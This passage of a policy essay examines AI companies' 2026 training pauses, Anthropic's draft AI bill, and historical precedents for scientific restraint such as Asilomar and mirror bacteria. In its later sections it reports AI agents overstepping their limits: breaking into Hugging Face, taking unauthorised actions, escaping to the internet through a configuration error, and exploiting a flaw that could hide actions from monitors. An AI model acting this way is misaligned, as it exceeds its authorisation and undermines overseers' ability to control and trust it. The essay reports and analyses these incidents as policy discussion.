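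The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the accusation. He thinks companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas people are arguing openly about AI and most of them distrust the industry. This makes crude capture harder, but companies can still influence details that attract little public attention, such as the choice of auditors.

Anthropic's advocacy also carries risks for the company. It warned in its share prospectus that its positions on safety could bring political backlash or harsher treatment than its competitors receive, and said it expected to continue anyway, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A company that cared only about its profits would have had good reason to say less about safety.

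Even if DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly to sell substitutes, the limits protected the ozone layer. A company's motive is a reason to read its proposals closely, but it does not determine whether they would make people safer.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional staff a draft federal law. It would require developers to test their strongest models, publish the findings and give outside evaluators access. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that smaller disasters would not qualify. AI-powered fraud would not qualify either, because the risk would have to come from a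 biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. No other agency could suspend it. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

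Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. He argued that the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems would not have met the draft bill's threshold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns. He suggested that this weakness might have a reason other than profit, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse a shutdown power.

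Anthropic had reason to worry about that, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But a company that wanted to protect its revenue from legitimate orders would ask for the same limits, so the draft alone cannot show which concern mattered more.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's lobbying in Washington, replied that the threshold came from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to determine which dangers a developer must plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could intervene. This difference weakens his defence, because a threshold that is reasonable for requiring a plan may be much too high for stopping a model.

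Cimino also defended the draft's improvements, such as letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. He promised to reconsider the threshold, clarify which powers states would keep and look for ways to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators. Wiener still thought the proposal protected the public too little, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

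The draft is some evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit the government's power over its own models. It is poor evidence that the company wants to shut out small competitors, because the rules were fairly mild and applied only to large developers. In both 2024 and 2026, Anthropic supported more regulation than most of its competitors did, but tried to narrow the government's power to act before a disaster.

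In late November, Amodei wrote that federal rules should set a minimum that states could exceed. This went further than Cimino's promise and addressed one of the main objections to the draft. But by then the Democrats had won Congress and Trahan had outlined the same change to the FRONTIER Act, so Anthropic was giving up something it was already unlikely to get.

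## When have researchers held back, and what made it possible?

Scientists and governments have sometimes slowed a valuable technology, or given it up, because they thought it dangerous or wrong. Grace uses such cases to argue against the common belief that technology advances whatever people decide. She thinks concern about safety or ethics has made progress far slower than it could have been in several fields, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research.

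She also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Penicillin went undeveloped because few people worked on it, so it is weaker evidence about AI, which many well-funded companies are already developing.

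People can also hold back without any agreement if they expect to suffer the harm themselves. Grace gives the example of eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without a treaty. If developers all believed that an AI system would probably kill its makers, they might not build it for the same reason. Restraint is harder when developers disagree about the danger or expect to profit before any harm arrives.

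### The AI Impacts case studies

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied three technologies from lists like Grace's. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises what he found.

Climate scientists held back from research on geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. They treated the subject as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal spoke out, and the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years. Opponents still object to experiments, partly because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, which can't be done without experiments.

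Safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned nuclear plants. Because companies built fewer plants, they also learned less about building them cheaply.

The third case was human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner. AI Impacts thinks ethics boards rarely approve them because people blame a board for a trial that goes wrong but give it little credit for one that saves lives.

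These figures describe what the world may have lost, not what any decision-maker gave up. A vaccine maker might have earned little more by finishing a month earlier, because people would still have wanted its vaccine a month later. AI Impacts considers this difference the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. An AI company collects the revenue from a new model itself, so it is more tempted to continue. Some of the restraint may also have been a mistake, since people died while waiting for vaccines.

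### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed the experiment.

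Within two years other scientists had found much easier ways to join DNA. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the leading method, so the request covered some signatories' own research.

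In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) writes that all scientists observed the moratorium, though many were annoyed by it. He was not a neutral witness, and nobody inspected laboratories. But Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, promised in writing to stop experiments he had already begun, and no major breach has come to light.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents. One of them, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned that if scientists did not take the lead, outsiders with less knowledge of the research and less sympathy for it would step in. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

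The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning, most participants backed the proposal that "the pause is over" and work should continue with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now wanted fewer restrictions.

The new rules matched safeguards to the estimated danger. The safest experiments needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while the riskiest needed airlocks, showers and filtered air. Scientists also agreed to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) kept a few experiments on hold, including those with genes from the most dangerous germs.

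The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference. The moratorium, which covered only some experiments, had therefore lasted about seven months. The safeguards lasted longer, and NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978.

Scientists had several reasons to comply. They expected to resume soon, and weakened bacteria gave them a safer way to run the experiments. NIH paid for the vast majority of this research and could withdraw its money, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out. Scientists also hoped to avoid legislation, and Congress passed none of the bills it considered. Unlike the Chicago physicists who petitioned President Truman, the biologists could stop the work themselves.

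Money became important earlier than is usually said. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Genentech built a human insulin gene from chemicals, because the rules were less strict for synthetic DNA than for DNA taken from people. Scientists had kept to a short moratorium before there was anything to sell, but some cut corners once they were competing to develop a product.

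### Did the scientists keep too much control?

Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in an open letter to the conference that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, thinks the organisers had to leave out military and industrial uses to win support for voluntary controls. Berg replies that such uses were still far off, and that the conference had to decide whether experiments already planned were safe. This is a reasonable defence of a short agenda, but Stanford's patent application shows that at least the commercial uses were not very far off.

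Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation protected scientists' independence in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not simply accept the Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA, and in 1976 their city council temporarily halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT. Yet the biologists, who had an interest in mild regulation, had chosen rules that proved stricter than they needed to be. By Berg's account, researchers have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

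### Editing human embryos

A person who develops from an embryo with edited DNA can pass the change on to their children and grandchildren. CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, made such edits much easier from 2012. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it.

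This consensus was less firm than it sounds. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui later cited its report in support of what he did.

In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had a reliable way to prevent him from passing it on, so the girls had little to gain. Several American scientists had known of He's plans and some tried to dissuade him, but none warned the public. A third edited child was born the following year.

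He apparently expected admiration, but scientists around the world condemned the experiment. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. In a survey published in 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies banned the practice, some with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it.

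In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium of about five years. David Baltimore, who had helped Berg run Asilomar, thought a moratorium would be too rigid. Governments never agreed to one, but researchers have mostly held back anyway. One reason is that most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos and choose a healthy one.

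Pressure to edit embryos may be growing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up, raised about $30 million for embryo-editing research in 2025, with Sam Altman among the investors. The company said it would not try to create a baby unless research showed the method was safe. He Jiankui's case suggests that bans and disgrace can deter most people but cannot reliably stop a determined individual with modest equipment.

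### The gain-of-function funding pause

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities. The disputed ones make a virus deadlier or better at spreading, so that scientists can learn which mutations to watch for in nature. In 2011 two teams modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. This caused alarm, and flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments. They planned to stop for 60 days but kept the pause going for a year.

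The US government ordered a longer pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. NIH halted 21 projects, then let ten resume as exceptions. The government could only ask privately funded researchers to stop, and it had no power over most foreign laboratories.

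In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause and introduced a special review for such projects. Within about a year the reviewers had approved two flu projects, including work by both teams behind the ferret experiments. Critics complained that the government did not publish the reviewers' names or reasons. The pause delayed the research by three years and led to the new review procedure, but did not end the research.

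President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025. He also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries that he thought lacked adequate oversight. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing a new policy. Meanwhile, NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and many scientists objected that these posed little danger of a pandemic.

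A funder can evidently stop research quickly when researchers depend on its grants, but deciding exactly what to stop is harder. The 2014 rule named three kinds of virus and still needed ten exceptions, while the broader 2025 order covered research that few people had considered gain-of-function.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in a left-handed or right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

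In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Some of the signatories were giving up a goal of their own, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who stopped working towards a mirror cell. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, researchers had assumed that mirror life would be harmless because it would hardly interact with ordinary life, and many changed their minds after discussing it in more depth.

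The signatories gave up relatively little by abandoning the goal. The field was small and poorly funded, and a finished cell was probably decades away. Chemistry World reported that the signatories thought mirror bacteria would have limited benefits and that chemists could make useful mirror molecules in other ways. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) mentions hopes for more stable medicines and long-lasting data storage, but nobody was selling either. Even so, a scientist's reputation can depend on an ambitious project, and these scientists concluded that theirs was too dangerous.

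Critics said the warning had said too little about how immune systems might respond and which existing drugs might work, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). UNESCO's bioethics committee went further than the signatories and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

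It is unclear whether work towards mirror bacteria has stopped. Scientists involved in the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody still aimed to create them. But WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) stated that scientists had begun early work towards them. WHO and the scientists may disagree about what counts as working towards a mirror cell. Laboratories still make mirror enzymes and other large molecules, which could become medicines but would also be parts of a mirror bacterium. Scientists who agree not to build the whole organism therefore still have to decide which of its parts they may build. BBC Science Focus reported that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing.

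### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Restraint can also fail when nobody is making a profit. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Soviet leaders soon expanded their own programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

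The genetic engineering that worried biologists at Asilomar also attracted Soviet planners. Yuri Ovchinnikov, who directed the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow, helped persuade his government to use it for weapons. Fredrickson's list of conference participants includes two scientists from that institute, though this does not mean they knew of the plan. As the conference ended, a Soviet delegate said that scientists could remain united in a politically divided world.

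In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it. The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans had also kept a secret programme. If so, Nixon's decision did not reassure them, because they had no way to check it. A government that expected its rival to cheat, and knew it could itself cheat undetected, had little reason to keep its promise.

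### How the cases compare with AI

| | Recombinant DNA | Embryo editing | Gain-of-function research | Mirror bacteria | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Little at first, a new industry soon after | Little until recently | Mostly research grants | Very little | No sales, but a possible military advantage |
| Who could do it | Laboratories in at least 13 countries | Many fertility clinics | A few dozen specialised teams | A few laboratories | A few governments |
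| Ease of detection | Fairly easy, since scientists publish | Hard before a birth | Easy for the funder | Fairly easy so far | Very hard |
| Substitutes | Weakened bacteria | Embryo screening | Safer methods for some questions | Chemically made mirror molecules | Nuclear weapons |
| Length of delay | Seven months, then strict rules | Since 2015, with one known breach | Three years, then a new pause in 2025 | Since December 2024 | None |
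| Who enforced it | Scientists, then NIH | National governments | US government | Scientists themselves | Nobody |

Frontier AI has some of the features that made restraint easier in past cases, including a small number of developers and warnings from their own researchers. Training also needs large data centres, which are much easier to find than a hidden laboratory. But AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine.

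Money is the largest difference. Berg's colleagues had nothing to sell in 1974, whereas the leading AI companies already have large businesses to protect. Berg doubted that a conference like Asilomar would work for disputes involving economic self-interest. AI companies also get money from customers and investors, so no single funder could stop them the way NIH stopped the flu researchers.

The substitutes available in AI are also less satisfactory. Biologists with weakened bacteria could still do most of their planned experiments, while an AI company that offered only narrow systems would lose customers who wanted a general one. AI is further along than mirror biology, and many more people's careers depend on it.

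A single breach might also matter more in AI. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, but one sufficiently dangerous AI system could threaten everyone. AI Impacts concludes that even norms and rules as effective as those for nuclear power might not be enough in that case. The biological cases therefore give more support to a short pause in a clearly defined kind of training, with agreed conditions for resuming, than to a permanent ban that every developer would have to obey.

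### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

These examples cannot show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for times when somebody held back. A list of ten resisted temptations would look the same whether people had faced 12 temptations or 100. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many more possible cases, including CFCs and human genetic engineering, but the group had investigated only three of them.

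Historians may also overlook many cases of successful restraint, because a technology that people quietly decide not to develop leaves few records. It can be hard to tell restraint from lack of interest, especially when nobody knows whether the technology would have worked.

Later events can change how a case looks. In the early 1980s the treaty on biological weapons could have looked like a success, because outsiders knew so little about Biopreparat. Recombinant DNA now seems safe, so it is easy to forget that the scientists who paused did not know it would be. Mirror bacteria are the hardest case to judge, because nobody can make a mirror cell yet and so nobody has had to give one up.

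## What has happened when AI companies held back?

AI companies have held back working models several times. This is a harder test of restraint than giving up mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet build. In the early cases, a company delayed a release but continued its research. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their training.

### GPT-2, Google's chatbots and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several fluent paragraphs. Amodei led the team that built it, as Tech Trenches points out. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

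Others had caught up by then. In August, two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The same month, Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, who later co-founded Conjecture, had also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. OpenAI has since called its worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but says the episode taught it to release models gradually and learn from how people use them. The nine-month delay cost the company little, since it had no product to sell.

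Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but put neither on general release. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's leaders told staff that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation.

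Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, little more than two months after ChatGPT appeared. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google had probably held back for commercial as well as ethical reasons, since a chatbot could have drawn people away from its search engine. It stopped holding back once ChatGPT's success made waiting look riskier than releasing a chatbot.

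Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, partly because it feared setting off a race to build stronger chatbots. ChatGPT set off that race anyway, so Anthropic's restraint delayed it by about three months at most. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

### The pauses of 2026

In the first half of 2026, companies still held back mainly by delaying releases. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches. In early June, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, had to set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

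In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Both companies soon stopped some of their work. The table lists their main pauses, delays and shelved releases up to early December.

| When in 2026 | What stopped | Trigger | Length | What continued | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's general release of Mythos | Danger to the public, in Anthropic's view | About four months | Releases of other Claude models | Customers could see it was not on sale |
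| July | OpenAI's use of frontier models in research that could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | Some work resumed quickly, some was still on hold in mid-August | Work without those tools | OpenAI |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | The attack, and tests of Astra | Two weeks | Smaller training runs | OpenAI |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs | OpenAI |
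| Summer | Some of Anthropic's training of unreleased models, and work on new product features | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | Other training | Anthropic |
| 20 September | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Security tests and existing products | OpenAI |
| Late September | OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No end date | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | The missing release was visible, the test results were not |
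| November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects | Anthropic, and perhaps METR's embedded staff |
| November | Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse | Until detection improves | Existing products | Customers can see what is on sale |
| November | Anthropic's use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Fear of runaway self-improvement | 14 days per model | Safety and security research | Anthropic |

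OpenAI's August pauses had two causes, and it is hard to say which mattered more. The attack had shown that its research systems were not secure. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the top danger level for hacking in its safety framework. The company had concluded this the night before, from a few days of test results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Altman announced the pause on 18 August and said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety.

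OpenAI said that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Under a new rule, OpenAI's staff should also stop any activity that sets off a serious alarm if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

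OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the top danger level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company still released Astra that month but restricted its most advanced hacking features. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) linked this change of launch strategy to the July attack. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests that people had disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model (*OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). These results suggest that the company made real improvements before the launch, though it might have made some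 of them without a pause.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had also paused some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the pause followed two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had pretraining researchers work on safeguards. Each reassigned team had to meet set security conditions before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These conditions are better protection than a fixed return date, because a team that falls behind has to stay until it meets them.

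OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found several ways, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

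Outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the repairs were good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its main safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

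The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation. Unlike the August and September pauses, this decision stopped a finished product, so OpenAI gave up sales as well as research time.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, between OpenAI's August and September pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators, the only step Anthropic took alone. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. As Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic later stated in its prospectus that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release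 timelines".

The second essay, of 30 November, explains why Amodei thinks his company should be at the frontier. His idea, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is that if a leading company shows that careful practices attract staff and customers, its rivals will copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

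Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing competitors into both. He thinks even the best safety practices are still far too weak to justify the speed. Amodei's concession that the strategy also works from second place supports part of this criticism, because if he is right, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

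Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models, and officials could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
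- Independent evaluators would have access much like an employee's.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Officials could stop the training or use of a model that reached a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the new rules. The powers to block a model go well beyond those in the draft bill Anthropic had shown congressional staff in October, which reserved blocking for imminent disasters.

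### How a waiting period would work

The proposed wait is meant to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds a better one. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The wait would also give people time to study each model before it helps design the next one.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and each model makes its research 10 per cent faster than the last. If the company waits 14 days before using each new model, researchers use the previous model for 14 of every 60 days. With a 60-day wait they are always one model behind, and with a 90-day wait they are two models behind half the time. The table shows how much research speed the company loses compared with using each model as soon as it is finished. The second row assumes that each model doubles the speed of research.

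| Effect of each new model on research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 2% lost | 9% lost | 13% lost |
| Twice as fast | 12% lost | 50% lost | 63% lost |

The example is simplified, because slower research would also delay the next model. But it shows why Amodei's comparison is reasonable: a waiting period has little effect while AI contributes only a little to research, and a much larger effect when self-improvement is fast. It also shows that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day period is mild compared with the law he wants.

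A company might get round the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as a major advance. It could also label capabilities research as safety research, which the voluntary version exempts. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety research, and has not said that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of them.

### OpenAI's reply

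A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which society could relax as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. They also wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

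Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict how fast models can improve one another without setting a final ceiling, whereas OpenAI's first principle would set a ceiling that a company could approach at any speed. OpenAI didn't give a figure or date for the ceiling or say who would enforce it. Altman called the ceiling a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A lower score is better. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reported that OpenAI thought perplexity, alongside other tests, was the most promising basis for thresholds, and that it promised to publish its own scores even though competitors could use them.

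It then did so, in the form of log-perplexity. On the usual definition, a score of 0.82 means the model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 44 per cent, and a score of 0.76 means 47 per cent. That small gap may matter a great deal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Microsoft followed with a score of 0.819 for one of its own models, calculated with the same test data.

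Mowshowitz points out a serious weakness in the measure. The models became far more capable between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, but their scores hardly changed because most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Scores are also hard to compare between companies that divide text into pieces differently. Still, the published scores are evidence of openness, since OpenAI gave its competitors information that it could have kept.

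Anthropic had published no such scores by early December. Mowshowitz suggests American securities law may be one reason, because the company was in a quiet period after its listing until 14 December and could be sued over figures missing from its prospectus. The listing may therefore have made it harder for Anthropic to be open about its progress while it was asking the industry to slow down.

### Did Anthropic really slow down?

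Besides moving one date in November, Anthropic transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the teams that run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It began to require specially restricted computers for training and running its most sensitive models. It had also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Transfers on this scale take many people away from other work, and employees would notice if they had not happened.

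The delay is harder to verify. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared Amodei's announcement on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. If so, the company could call an ordinary gap between training runs a pause.

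Tech Trenches raises the same problem, that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. It also notes that the prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. The essay therefore re-announced, as an act of responsibility, a delay that Anthropic had earlier described as a possible commercial disadvantage. But the earlier disclosure also makes the delay more credible, since a company can be sued for a false statement in a prospectus. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

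METR's embedded staff might be able to see when pretraining starts, but they could not easily tell when it would have started otherwise. To work that out, they would need earlier plans or chip reservations, which METR could ask to see.

METR's separate review gives no sign of an overall slowdown at Anthropic before November. METR estimated that the company's progress in October was about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae reported. Anthropic's own index of test results gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

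METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff guessed that the latest model made them 12 times as productive. A worker who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. METR also warned that its measurements could exaggerate the acceleration, because test scores favour tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

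The finding shows that Anthropic's earlier restraint, including four months without a general release of Mythos, had not prevented faster research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic could use such models internally. The finding does not show that Amodei broke a promise, because most of the year that METR studied came before his September essay, which asked the whole industry to slow down and did not promise that Anthropic would do so alone.

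A six-week stop is also small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and then improved at twice its old rate for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make about as much progress that year as it would have made in 1.8 years at the old rate. The real effect of the stop would be even smaller, because other research continued during the delay.

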